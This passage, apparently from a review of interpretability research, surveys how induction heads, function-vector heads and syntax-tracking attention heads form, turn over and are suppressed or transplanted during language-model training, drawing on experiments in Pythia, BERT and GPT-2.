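By the end of training, the models chose the correct token in only about 4 to 5 percent of the test sequences, so a loss of 3.1 points is large in relative terms but small enough for chance differences to matter. For this reason, Xu compared each removal with four to eight random ones. Accuracy must have been higher earlier in training, since removing the early heads once lowered it by over 10 points, more than the models' entire final accuracy. Xu's conclusion that the ability stays stable while its heads change therefore holds only loosely for this test. Each model was also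 trained only once, so what happened to any particular head may be specific to that run.

Heads involved in tasks other than induction can also be replaced during training. Tigges and colleagues studied sentences that name two people and then have one of them give something to the other, whose name the model must predict. In the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, one head began copying the correct name after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. Other heads took over, and performance barely changed. The researchers also tested how much the task depended on each link between types of head. These dependencies stayed fairly constant after the circuit had formed, so the model kept solving the task the same way even as the heads involved changed.

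*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports a similar pattern for the heads that make a verb agree with its subject. None of the models it examined had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 as at step 143,000. In Pythia 1B, two heads in layer 15 dominated early in training, but by step 18,000 a head in layer 13 was the most important.

### Induction heads that become function-vector heads

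A head can also switch from induction to a more abstract way of using context. Yin and Steinhardt tracked this change in function-vector heads, which represent the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. To identify these heads, they recorded each head's average output on prompts with correct examples, such as countries paired with their capitals. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, which hid the task, and replaced the head's output with the recorded average. The head's function-vector score is the resulting rise in the probability of the correct answer.

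Yin and Steinhardt computed induction and function-vector scores at eight checkpoints of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000, and their scores rose sharply before levelling off. Function-vector heads appeared at about step 16,000 and strengthened gradually until the end of training. Few-shot accuracy began to improve when induction heads appeared and kept improving as the function-vector heads developed.

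Many of the strongest function-vector heads started as induction heads. Their prefix-matching scores rose with those of the other induction heads, then declined as their function-vector scores grew. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed from a function-vector head into an induction head.

One of two possible explanations is that a head first learns to copy from context and later replaces copying with a method that works better for few-shot tasks. This fits the timing and the one-way change, but some function-vector heads never had a high induction score, so not every function-vector head needs to start by copying.

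In the other explanation, function-vector heads combine induction with a further mechanism, and their induction scores fall only because they divide their attention among more uses. Yin and Steinhardt consider this less likely, because few-shot accuracy drops sharply even when they remove only function-vector heads outside the top 2 percent by induction score. That argument is not decisive, because those heads may still perform some induction. Function-vector heads typically score higher on induction than 90 to 95 percent of all heads. Yin and Steinhardt suggest testing this more directly by removing induction heads during training and seeing whether function-vector heads still develop.

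Given this change of role, a head that looks like an inactive sink in Xu's results could still do useful work on ordinary prompts. Xu classified heads by their attention on random tokens, which contain no task to infer, and tested only how removing the heads affected induction. Nobody has yet measured function-vector scores for the heads that dropped out of Xu's induction sets.

### Early induction heads in a model that grows deeper

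Heads turn over in ordinary models, but training can also deliberately reuse early heads. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, studied this with depth growth, which starts with a shallow network and adds layers by copying existing ones. Their largest grown model began with four layers, and each growth event duplicated the middle four until the model had 36 layers and about 3 billion parameters. Each copy started with the same weights as its original, then trained independently.

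Because the program records every duplication, the researchers could trace each final head back to one of the 64 heads in the original network. The twelve heads with the highest final prefix-matching scores came from only four original heads. Two of these four already had high scores before the first growth event, which came after about 2,750 of 42,400 training steps. Each original head had nine descendants in the finished model, counting itself, so these two produced 18 of the 576 final heads but ten of the twelve strongest induction heads.

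The copies did not always behave like their ancestors. Average prefix-matching scores fell immediately after the early growth events, when the new layers disturbed the flow of information, and recovered with further training. Some copies kept strong induction patterns, while others did not rank among the top twelve heads. One of the two original heads kept a high score but fell outside the top twelve, which included three of its copies.

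Function-vector heads again developed later than induction heads. Their ancestry was less concentrated, since the twelve strongest came from eight original heads.

Kapl and colleagues also compared the grown model with an ordinary 36-layer model trained on the same 100 billion tokens. When they replaced the outputs of many induction heads with average values, the grown model lost more few-shot performance than the ordinary model and more of its advantage at later token positions. The descendants of the early induction heads therefore contributed to the finished model's performance as well as its attention patterns. In both models, however, few-shot performance depended more on function-vector heads.

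The result does not show that early induction heads would last in an ordinary model. Growth copies their weights into new layers, which gives each early head several chances to survive, and the researchers trained only one model of each type. Their tracing also works backwards from the strongest final heads, so, like Xu's count of how early the final heads appear, it would miss any early induction heads that left no strong descendants.

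## Grammar-following attention heads in BERT

Some attention heads specialise in grammatical relations between words. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) tracks these heads during BERT's training and changes the training objective to encourage or discourage them. BERT is a masked language model, which predicts hidden tokens from the words on both sides, so its heads can attend to later words as well as earlier ones.

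### Reading a parse from attention

A dependency parse links each word in a sentence to its parent, the word it modifies. In "birds build ugly nests", the parent of "ugly" is "nests", and the parent of "nests" is "build". In a trained BERT, one head may connect adjectives with their nouns while another connects objects with their verbs. Chen and colleagues call this specialisation syntactic attention structure.

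To measure it, they treat each head as a crude parser. For each word, the head's predicted parent is the other word with the strongest attention to or from it. They then select the most accurate head for each grammatical relation. The unlabeled attachment score (UAS) is the share of all grammatical links that the selected heads recover. For example, suppose a text has 300 adjective links and 200 object links. If the best adjective head recovers 240 and the best object head recovers 100, the UAS is 340/500, or 68 percent.

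The evaluation uses the correct parses to select attention heads, so a high UAS shows that grammar can be recovered from the attention, but not that the model uses it. Many words are also next to their syntactic parents, so a head that always attends to a neighbouring word will identify some parents correctly.

Chen and colleagues locate a sudden change in a curve f by finding the step t that maximises

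[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)].

This is the gain over the next Δ steps minus the gain over the previous Δ steps. If the UAS is 0.20, 0.22, 0.52 and 0.54 at steps 15,000, 20,000, 25,000 and 30,000, and Δ is 5,000, the difference is 0.28 at step 20,000 and −0.28 at step 25,000. The break is therefore at step 20,000, where the jump begins. The formula returns a step for any curve, even a smooth one, so a break is meaningful only if the change is large.

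### Syntactic attention rises before grammar scores

Chen and colleagues trained the standard 12-layer BERT on books and Wikipedia with three random seeds and analysed the first 300,000 steps. Each step used 256 sequences of 512 tokens, or about 131,000 tokens, so 100,000 steps come to about 13 billion tokens. The paper's figure of 13 million is inconsistent with this batch size.

The grammar test was BLiMP, a benchmark of 67,000 sentence pairs such as "These patients do respect themselves" and the same sentence ending in "himself". A sentence's score is the sum of the log-probabilities the model gives to each token when that token alone is hidden. The model is correct if the grammatical sentence scores higher, so guessing gives 50 percent.

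The loss dropped steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. The UAS spiked at the start of this drop and then levelled off. The loss kept falling, and BLiMP accuracy began to rise sharply later in the drop. However, accuracy on a few of the BLiMP tests fell when the UAS spiked.

To measure the complexity of the model's representations, the researchers estimated their intrinsic dimension, which is how many dimensions the model's summary vectors for different texts effectively fill, using the distances from each vector to its two nearest neighbours. Intrinsic dimension fell for most of training, and steeply just before the UAS spike, but it rose between the spike and the BLiMP break. Chen and colleagues call this interval a memorisation phase, though a rise in dimension does not by itself show that the model was memorising. Hoogland and colleagues saw a different measure of complexity,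 the local learning coefficient, fall shortly before induction heads formed. That coefficient describes the loss around the weights, not the spread of representations, so the two falls may be unrelated.

The jumps do not seem to come from how progress was measured. They remained when the researchers replaced the UAS with the average attention between linked words, and BLiMP accuracy with the relative probability of the grammatical sentence. They also remained when the horizontal axis showed how far the weights had moved instead of the number of training steps, so unusually large updates cannot explain them.

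Chen and colleagues looked for the same sequence in MultiBERTs, a public set of 25 BERT models, five of which have intermediate checkpoints. In those five, the UAS had levelled off by step 20,000, and most of the BLiMP gain seems to have come by then too. The checkpoints are too far apart to show which rose first.

### Rewarding and penalising syntactic attention

To test whether grammatical ability needs syntactic attention, the researchers added a term to the training loss:

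loss = masked-word loss + λ · Σ γ(i, j), summed over all grammatically linked pairs of words i and j,

γ(i, j) = max A(i, j) + max A(j, i), where each maximum is over all heads in all layers.

A positive λ penalises attention between linked words, and a negative λ rewards it. Because γ uses the strongest head for each pair, moving the same attention pattern to a different head does not avoid the penalty. An automatic parser supplied the links for the training text.

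The table gives averages over three seeds. GLUE is a collection of language-understanding tasks. The researchers trained each model further for these tasks before testing it.

| Syntactic attention | Loss, 100,000 steps | GLUE, 100,000 steps | BLiMP, 100,000 steps | Loss, 300,000 steps | BLiMP, 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.55 | 0.75 |
| rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 2.17 | 0.77 |
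| penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 1.76 | 0.62 |
| penalised for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 1.55 | 0.76 |

Models penalized throughout training never had a clear UAS spike or a clear break in BLiMP accuracy. They still scored 0.67 on BLiMP, well above chance, so part of what the benchmark tests does not require syntactic attention. Worse training alone is unlikely to explain their lower score, because the rewarded models had an even higher loss and still matched the ordinary models on BLiMP.

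The rewarded models gained no clear grammatical advantage from their extra syntactic attention. Their BLiMP accuracy began to rise sharply after the UAS did but before the UAS levelled off. Chen and colleagues infer that syntactic attention may only need to reach some threshold.

The penalty may affect more than grammar. Many grammatically linked words are neighbours, so the penalty also discourages attention to nearby words, and the penalised models did attend less to them. Chen and colleagues accept that the important structure may be something closely associated with syntactic attention rather than syntactic attention itself. Penalising attention between words that are equally close but not grammatically linked would help separate these possibilities.

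### A competing strategy

The penalised models' loss also dropped suddenly, at about step 6,000. This was well before the ordinary models' main drop, and the penalised models' loss was briefly the lower of the two. Chen and colleagues conclude that the penalised models had found an alternative strategy, which syntactic attention normally suppresses.

They suspect that this strategy relies on distant words. To test this, they hid one token in a short passage and measured the model's probability for it with different amounts of surrounding text. The penalised models improved first on the longest passages and then on progressively shorter ones. This reverses the usual progression from short to long n-grams, perhaps because the penalty made nearby words harder to use. The ordinary models improved on all lengths at about the time of the UAS spike, but their checkpoints were too far apart to show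 whether one length came first.

If the two strategies compete, briefly suppressing syntactic attention might help, so the researchers applied the penalty for different lengths of time and then removed it. After 3,000 steps of suppression, the UAS spike that followed came sooner and was larger than in ordinary training. The loss at step 100,000 was 0.02 nats lower, which corresponds to probabilities about 2 percent higher for the right tokens. This difference was statistically significant, but the comparison favours suppression because the researchers had chosen 3,000 steps for giving the lowest loss at that checkpoint. By step 300,000 the advantage was no longer significant.

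Removing the penalty at about step 6,000, during the alternative strategy's own transition, gave the worst loss, GLUE and BLiMP scores of any release time. Removing it later did less damage, but UAS never spiked. The pattern was similar when the researchers tested every model 50,000 steps after its release, so a shorter recovery time does not fully explain the late-released models' results. These effects began during the first 10,000 steps, while the learning rate was still rising, and a different schedule might change which release times are harmful.

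### Dependence and competition

Chen and colleagues distinguish dependence from competition among the things a model learns. Grammatical ability seems to depend on syntactic attention, because the sharp BLiMP gain came after the UAS spike, moved when the spike moved, and did not appear when the penalty prevented the spike. Syntactic attention and the alternative strategy seem to compete, because suppressing syntactic attention made the alternative appear earlier, and a model that had already made the transition to the alternative could no longer make the transition to syntactic attention.

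The order of stages doesn't show which of these relations holds. An early stage may come first because a later one depends on it, or because it is easier to learn and delays a competing solution, as the unigram solution may do in Markov chains. The same structure can also support one ability and hinder another. In BERT, syntactic attention comes before the improvement in grammar that depends on it, and it also seems to hinder the use of distant context.

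### Why intervene during training

Earlier evidence that grammar-following heads matter came from fully trained models. Researchers had found heads whose attention matches grammatical relations, and had shown that removing these heads does more damage than removing others. Chen and colleagues consider both findings weak evidence. Such a head may be a by-product of training that contributes nothing. It may also have been useful only early in training, and removing it can still do harm if other parts of the network have adapted to its output.

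Changing the training process avoids the second problem because the rest of the network cannot adapt to the structure. Like the smeared-key experiment, it tests how an ability develops, but it does not show that a finished model still uses the structure. Chen and colleagues note that the penalised models eventually developed other ways to represent some grammatical abilities.

Across the 25 finished MultiBERTs models, which differ only in their random seeds, UAS did not correlate significantly with either BLiMP accuracy or loss. The paper reports R² values of −317 for BLiMP and −2,821 for loss, which cannot describe an ordinary regression line, since such a line never predicts its own data worse than their average does. The lack of correlation is compatible with the claim of dependence if the effect has a threshold. If all 25 models have enough syntactic attention, small differences above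 that level need not affect their grammar, just as the extra syntactic attention in the rewarded models brought no clear benefit.

Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, found a similar gap across 32 finished models of different kinds. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recover dependency parses from the models' internal vectors. The probes' accuracy did not predict the models' BLiMP scores for any of the three types of probe. On individual topics, the correlation was significant only for agreement between pronouns and the words they refer to, and a control probe that ignored grammar could also correlate strongly with one of the tests on that topic. Comparing finished models is therefore a poor way to find out whether grammatical structure matters, although these probes used internal vectors, not attention.

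### Replications and challenges

The closest replication is *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (Aoyama and Wilcox, 2025), which tracked UAS and BLiMP accuracy in two kinds of next-token predictor, small GPT-2 models and three Pythia models. In Pythia, the UAS jumped at about 0.5 billion tokens and BLiMP accuracy rose immediately afterwards. The in-context learning score improved most between 1 and 2 billion tokens, when the induction heads formed. The order is less clear in GPT-2. BLiMP accuracy was already rising at 4 million tokens, paused at around 32 to 64 million, when the UAS jumped, and then rose again.

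Aoyama and Wilcox also applied the syntactic penalty to a two-layer GPT-2. With λ = 0.001, UAS rose briefly and then fell almost to zero. With λ = 0.01, it barely rose. After the point where the jump normally happens, BLiMP accuracy was highest without a penalty and lowest with the stronger penalty. This extends the evidence for dependence beyond BERT, though the same doubt about attention to nearby words applies.

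As language models train, their word probabilities first get better at predicting how long people take to read each word, then often get worse. This decline usually begins at about the time of the UAS jump. By the end of training, the penalised models tended to predict reading times better than the ordinary model, even though their grammar was worse.

To find out how much text BERT needs to develop syntactic attention, Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, trained four-layer models on fixed sets of 1,000 to 60,000 sequences. Models trained on small sets overfitted early and never developed syntactic attention. With enough text, the UAS rose abruptly during training as the loss dropped, at all four learning rates they tried. The four most common grammatical relations emerged at about the same dataset size. The study supports the finding that syntactic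 attention appears suddenly, but it does not test what depends on that attention, because it did not measure BLiMP or suppress the heads.

Catteau and colleagues also analysed a much simpler attention layer that must find one informative token among random ones. In a limiting case, they could calculate when its heads first align with a hidden pattern in the data:

training time ≈ (1/C) · ln(√D / η) and sequences needed ≈ (ρ/C) · D.

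D is the length of each token's vector, η is the size of the starting weights, and ρ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. C measures how sharply the loss begins to fall as a head starts to learn the pattern. A pattern with a large C takes less time and less data to learn. Some stages may therefore come early because the data support them strongly, even if later stages don't depend on them.

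In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) studied four heads in the fully trained GPT-2 small that attend from verbs to their subjects. In a sentence such as "The flower by the bed is …", they forced these heads to attend only to "bed", then checked whether the model preferred "made", which suits a bed, to "blooming", which suits a flower. A score of 1 means the model behaves as if the true subject were the only noun, and 0 as if the other noun were. The average score fell only from 0.94 to 0.72, so the model still mostly followed the true subject, which challenges the view that it relies mainly on these heads to link verbs to their subjects.

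Redirecting four random heads had a larger effect on this measure in 12 percent of the simulated comparisons. On a second measure, which uses the probabilities of all possible next words, random heads had the larger effect in only 3.5 percent. The subject heads therefore have some influence, but the model must also get information about the subject in other ways. The test covers 48 sentences of a single type.

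*Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports a more positive result from amplifying the output of three heads in Pythia 1B. Accuracy improved or stayed the same on BLiMP sentences in which a word has moved from its usual place, as "what" has in "what did she buy". These heads can evidently support grammatical predictions, but amplifying them does not test whether the model depends on them.

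Citing work by Chen and colleagues, Timkey and Linzen suggest that GPT-2's subject heads may be remnants of an earlier stage of training in which they mattered more. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* reports that the heads that handle subject-verb agreement in Pythia keep changing after the models have learned the task. Ten 410-million-parameter models had a median accuracy of 97 percent by step 2,000. In most of them, the number of neurons needed to control agreement then shrank, while accuracy changed little. When the leading head changed in Pythia 1B, many of the same neurons stayed important and began to send their information through the new head. Timkey and Linzen could not check whether this happened to GPT-2's subject heads because no intermediate checkpoints of GPT-2 are public, but they propose repeating their test on Pythia's checkpoints.

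## Experiments that suppress, strengthen or transplant the induction circuit

The BERT experiments tested whether grammar depends on syntactic attention by changing how the model trained. Researchers have studied induction in the same way, by suppressing it, strengthening it or supplying a working circuit before training starts. If later abilities need the induction stage, models that skip it should develop those abilities late or not at all.

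### Training without a reward for copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, suppressed induction by giving a model no reward for successful copying. They call the method HAPAX, after hapax legomenon, the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text. During training, it leaves out the loss on the token x(j) whenever

(x(j − 1), x(j)) = (x(i − 1), x(i)) for some earlier position i.

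In "the cat saw the dog and the cat ran", HAPAX leaves the second "cat" out of the training loss because "the cat" has already occurred. The model still sees the repeated words in its input. "Dog" does count towards the loss, although an induction head would have predicted "cat" there. Copying can therefore only raise the loss, because HAPAX penalises wrong copies without rewarding correct ones.

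Şahin and colleagues trained two models with 1 billion parameters from scratch on the same 41.7 billion tokens of The Pile, using the settings of the Pythia models. One was trained normally and the other with HAPAX, which left out 31.7 percent of the tokens. As a control, they trained a third model for 5,000 steps, leaving out the same number of tokens from each text but choosing them at random. They gave each model 25 random tokens followed by the first 24 again, and checked whether it predicted the 25th.

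| Model at step 5,000 | Accuracy on repeated random tokens | Loss on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.7 percent | 2.67 |
| Random tokens left out | 93.5 percent | 2.70 |
| HAPAX | 13.3 percent | 3.76 |

The control shows that the loss of copying came from which tokens HAPAX left out, and not from the smaller amount of training.

In the standard model, 12 of the 128 attention heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8, most of them suddenly. In the HAPAX model only one did, after a gradual rise over 1,800 steps. Six of the HAPAX model's ten highest-scoring heads made the correct token less likely instead of copying it, compared with two in the standard model. One would expect this from a training loss that penalises wrong copies and ignores correct ones.

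### Few-shot tasks that copying cannot solve

The researchers next tested both models on 34 tasks in which the model has to produce an answer instead of copying one. For example, after "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" the answer is "Cairo". Each prompt contained five examples.

Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples by chance, and a model can score well by repeating the examples' answers. Şahin and colleagues therefore ran a second version in which no example had the same answer as the test question. The table gives average accuracy in percent at the end of training.

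| Type of task | Standard model | HAPAX | Standard model, answer excluded | HAPAX, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and capitals (8 tasks) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| World knowledge (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation of single words (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Classifying whole passages (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
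| All 34 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

HAPAX's small deficit in the ordinary version comes entirely from the three classification tasks. Without them, HAPAX would average 20.4 percent and the standard model 18.8 percent.

The version with the answer excluded probably makes the HAPAX model look better than it is. Every answer in a prompt follows the same separator, and the HAPAX model was trained to expect that whatever followed a token before is unlikely to follow it again. It therefore tends to avoid the answers given in the examples, which in this version are all wrong. The effect should be largest when there are only two labels, such as positive and negative, because all five examples then carry the wrong label. On the sentiment task, excluding the answer raised the HAPAX model's accuracy from 17.4 to 36.8 percent and cut the standard model's from 64.6 to 2.7.

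The word-form and translation tasks are a fairer comparison because their answers rarely recur and the two versions give nearly the same scores. The HAPAX model did better on both kinds of task. Part of its lead may come from making fewer wrong copies, but it could clearly still infer a task from examples.

The HAPAX model did not acquire the ability late, either. In two further runs of each model, accuracy with the answer excluded stayed below 3 percent until step 3,000 and then rose at similar times in both. The burst of induction in the standard models was over by then, but the HAPAX models had no such burst. The order of events in the standard models therefore does not show that the burst prepared them for few-shot learning.

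Function-vector heads also developed under HAPAX, and few-shot accuracy still depended on them. This experiment is close to the test Yin and Steinhardt had proposed. Its result suggests that function-vector heads can develop without a period of strong induction first, although many normally start out as induction heads.

### Why the in-context learning score mostly tracks copying

On the usual in-context learning score, the HAPAX model appears never to have learned to use context. In one of the further runs, the standard model's score reached −0.45 nats at step 1,600 and then settled at about −0.42. The HAPAX model's score stayed near zero until step 1,800 and then became positive, which means its predictions were worse at the 500th token than at the 50th.

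The score behaves this way because a longer text contains more material to copy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 percent of tokens at position 50 and 30 percent at position 500 complete a repeated bigram, and that copying lowers the loss on each of these tokens by 2 nats. Learning to copy then lowers the average loss by 0.2 nats at position 50 and 0.6 nats at position 500, so the score improves by 0.4 nats even if the model has learned no other use of context. Conversely, avoiding repetition worsens a model's score, because the repetitions it fails to predict become more common later in the text.

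Şahin and colleagues recalculated the score using only texts in which copying could not predict either token. On these texts, the standard model showed no sudden improvement, and its score was statistically indistinguishable from the HAPAX model's. The abrupt change in the usual score therefore comes mostly from the model learning to copy. This weakens one part of Olsson and colleagues' case for their hypothesis, the inference that the abrupt change reflects a broad new ability.

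It also affects how to read *Mechanistic Data Attribution*. In that study, removing the training samples that most promoted induction heads in Pythia models worsened the in-context learning score, and duplicating them improved it. The paper presents this as direct causal evidence that induction heads drive in-context learning. But better copying also improves its version of the score, which compares the 500th token with the average of the first 50, so much of the result may simply reflect a change in how well the models copy.

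### How far HAPAX suppressed the circuit

HAPAX weakened induction without eliminating it. At the end of training, accuracy on repeated random tokens was 66 percent below the standard model's. The gap had been larger at step 5,000, so the model had probably regained some copying. The few-shot results don't show whether a small amount of induction is necessary.

To suppress induction further, a stricter variant also left out tokens that completed a merely similar bigram, since a model can get some practice at copying from near-identical tokens, such as "National" with and without a leading space. This excluded 52.5 percent of all tokens, and accuracy on repeated random tokens ended 89 percent below the standard model's. Few-shot accuracy fell to 10.9 percent, or 12.8 percent with the answer excluded, though single-word translation improved to 7.9 percent. There was no control with 52.5 percent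 of tokens left out at random, so the lower averages could equally mean that the remaining induction had been helping or that the model had lost too much ordinary training.

Even the basic rule removes some training other than practice at copying. For example, it excludes a second "of the" in a text, which a model can predict from corpus statistics alone.

HAPAX also leaves the first half of the circuit, the previous-token heads, in place. These heads are useful for other purposes, such as assembling words from their pieces, which Şahin and colleagues suggest is why some prefix matching survives. When they removed the two strongest previous-token heads from the standard model, its accuracy fell almost to zero. The HAPAX model lost less accuracy, so it seems to spread the work over more components. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can skip the burst of induction heads, but not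 whether it can skip the previous-token stage.

The main results come from one run of each model. The two further runs reproduced the pattern with other random seeds, a different number format and different hardware. The standard models had 8 and 9 heads above 0.8, and the HAPAX models had 1 and 2. A larger pair with 2.8 billion parameters also reproduced the pattern. HAPAX scored 25.2 percent and the standard model 23.0, or 30.3 and 18.4 with the answer excluded. All these models are weak by current standards, and on many of the tasks both models in a pair failed most of the time. More demanding kinds of in-context learning, which only larger models acquire, could depend on induction in ways these tasks would not reveal.

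Before settling on HAPAX, the researchers tried to suppress the induction heads directly. They first added the prefix-matching score to the loss as a penalty. When they calculated the score on random sequences, the model learned to keep it low there but still copied in ordinary text. When they calculated it on the training text, the scores fell, but the model learned to attend one position away from the usual place and copied from there. They also reset the weights of any head whose score passed 0.3, but a 160-million-parameter model then formed about three times as many induction heads as usual. Models kept learning to copy as long as copying helped them predict the text. Any penalty on an attention pattern could have the same weakness, including the one on syntactic attention in BERT.

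### Choosing tokens by their effect on the circuit

HAPAX selects tokens by a fixed rule about the text. *Patterning* selects them by measuring which ones the circuit responds to. It relies on the susceptibilities from the embryology study, which estimate how each head would change if a token became slightly more common. Arrange these numbers in a matrix χ with one row for each head and one column for each token. A small change dh in the weights given to the tokens then changes the heads by approximately

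dμ = χ · dh.

The method runs this equation backwards. It starts from a desired change in the heads and calculates the smallest change in the data that should produce it,

dh = χ⁺ · dμ,

where χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse, the nearest thing to an inverse for a matrix that isn't square. The calculation becomes simple once χ is broken into components,

χ = Σ σₖ · uₖvₖᵀ,

each of which links a pattern across heads, uₖ, to a pattern across tokens, vₖ, with strength σₖ. If the desired change is u₂, the answer is v₂/σ₂. In the small language model that Hoogland and colleagues studied, the second component links the induction circuit with repeated bigrams, so a token's value along v₂ indicates how strongly it engages the circuit. The most negative values belong to tokens such as those in "cytosolic phospholipase" in a biology abstract, from the second appearance of the term onwards.

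The researchers retrained the same two-layer model with a new weight on each token's loss. If z is the token's value along the second component,

weight = 1 for z ≥ 0,

weight = 1 + (a − 1) · |z| / 2 for −2 < z < 0,

weight = a for z ≤ −2.

They trained four models for each of four values of a.

| a | Weight at z = −1 | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | almost none formed |
| 1 | 1 | usually one, sometimes two |
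| 2 | 1.5 | formed earlier, with higher scores |
| 4 | 2.5 | formed earlier, with higher scores, often three |

Without the strongest induction patterns, the induction stage barely happened, even though training continued past its usual time. Of the four models whose losses on ordinary text the paper compares, the one with a = 0 had the highest, and its loss began to differ from the unaltered model's at about the time when the circuit normally forms. The unaltered model had the lowest loss, so extra weight on induction patterns did not reduce loss.

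Previous-token scores changed in much the same way as prefix-matching scores. In this model, the other uses of previous-token attention, such as predicting trigrams, were apparently not enough for previous-token heads to develop fully once induction no longer lowered the training loss.

The experiment lacks a control run in which the same number of random tokens lost their weight, which HAPAX includes. With a = 0, the heads also responded differently to word endings, parts of words and numbers, so the intervention was not perfectly selective. Measuring the susceptibilities took about 500 times as much computation as training the model, so the researchers measured them on only enough text for 4,000 steps and reused that text for a run of about 20,000 steps.

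Almost any theory of learning would predict that a model without a reward for induction won't learn it, so this result barely tests the theory behind the method. A second experiment in the same paper is a harder test. The researchers trained transformers to recognise correctly nested brackets, using data that also fitted a cruder rule, which only checks that the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal. They then used susceptibilities to find examples that should make one of the two solutions more complex, and therefore less likely to be learned. Adding sequences that were almost correctly nested made all 100 retrained models adopt the cruder rule, as predicted. Adding sequences with almost equal counts moved models towards the nesting rule, also as predicted, but it did this by making the nesting solution simpler, not by making the cruder one more complex as intended.

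### Extra practice at copying

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested whether more practice at copying improves few-shot learning, as it should if induction heads are the limiting factor. They trained models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, with three runs each. They inserted into The Pile snippets of 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 again. At the start of training, a snippet preceded half of the natural passages, and this share shrank steadily to zero. Other models received snippets whose second half was reversed, or a mixture of both kinds. All models of one size trained for the same number of updates, so the snippets replaced some natural text.

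The practice had little effect on standard benchmarks. At 1 billion parameters, the ordinary model averaged 24.2 percent and the best of the others averaged 24.3 percent. The ordinary model was clearly the best at this size on 19 simple few-shot tasks of the kind Şahin and colleagues used. It also had lower perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) on natural text, at 14.1 against 14.9.

Removing induction heads hurt the ordinary models most. The table shows how few-shot performance changed, relative to each intact model, after Sabry and Belz removed either the top 2 percent of induction heads in every layer or the same number of random heads.

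| Parameters | Ordinary training, induction heads | Ordinary training, random heads | Copying practice, induction heads | Copying practice, random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6 percent | +17.0 percent | −4.9 percent | +7.3 percent |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6 percent | −4.2 percent | −10.3 percent | +3.8 percent |
| 1 billion | −19.5 percent | −4.0 percent | −14.5 percent | −2.6 percent |

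Sabry and Belz conclude that practice produced induction heads that the model relied on less, perhaps because several heads could substitute for one another. The results are noisy, since removing random heads produced a 17 percent gain, but at every size the induction heads mattered more after ordinary training than after practice.

The evidence that practice strengthened induction is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The effect appeared at the two smaller model sizes, but at 1 billion parameters the ordinary model had higher early peaks and 12 heads with a positive induction score, compared with 6 in the model that had practised forward copying. Sabry and Belz examined only finished models, so the heads they describe as emerging "earlier" are in earlier layers, and their experiment cannot show whether practice made the induction stage happen sooner in training. It does show that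 a model's few-shot ability need not grow with the amount of copying in its training data.

### Transplanting the circuit into an untrained model

Fittschen and colleagues took the opposite approach from HAPAX and gave a new model the induction circuit at the start of training. They were investigating pre-pretraining, a short first phase of training on other data that can make the main phase more efficient. They trained a 127-million-parameter donor model on up to 100 million words. They replaced its tokenizer, embeddings and output layer, which removed everything tied to particular words, and trained it again on new English text.

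The donor's remaining layers still provided a large head start. After 10 million words of the second phase, the best English donors had a perplexity 45 percent lower than a model that started from random weights. The reduction was 35 percent for German donors and 37 percent for Turkish donors, so most of the benefit did not depend on training on English. It was 20 percent for a donor trained only on part-of-speech tags, such as "noun" and "verb", and 11 percent for a donor trained on an artificial language of matching brackets.

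The English and part-of-speech donors had formed induction circuits in the first phase, but the bracket donor had not. Within a single run of the second phase, the English donor's advantage over the random model was largest while only the English donor had induction heads. The advantage mostly disappeared between 15 and 30 million words, as the random model formed induction heads too.

To test whether the circuit caused the advantage, the researchers copied parts of the English donor into an otherwise random model. They also did the reverse, randomizing the same parts of the donor and leaving the rest intact. After 30 million words, they measured how much of the donor's advantage each model had.

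| Components | Copied into a random model | Re-initialised in the donor |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | 14 percent | 30 percent |
| Six circuit heads | 15 percent | 59 percent |
| First layer and six circuit heads | 79 percent | 6 percent |
| First layer and six random heads | 37 percent | 28 percent |
| Six random heads | −12 percent | 97 percent |

The six circuit heads are two previous-token heads and four induction heads. Together with the first layer, they provided most of the head start, and the donor kept almost none of it without them. The heads did little without the first layer because its MLP writes the same fixed vector at every position, and the previous-token heads depend on that vector to attend by position alone. Because the transplant included the whole first layer, it contained 7.7 percent of the model's weights, considerably more than a minimal circuit would. But six random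 heads with the same first layer gave less than half the benefit of the circuit heads.

### A circuit built by hand

The copied weights might still have contained some hidden knowledge of language. To rule this out, Fittschen and colleagues wrote an induction circuit into a random model themselves. They measured a few statistics of the donor's circuit on random tokens and put their own circuit in the same heads, but copied no weights. It has four parts:

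- Three first-layer heads attend to the current token and write its identity into one reserved part of the residual stream.
- The first MLP writes a constant vector at every position.
- Two previous-token heads use the constant to attend one position back, and write that token's identity into a second reserved part.
- Four induction heads compare the current token with the second part, then copy the token at the matching position.

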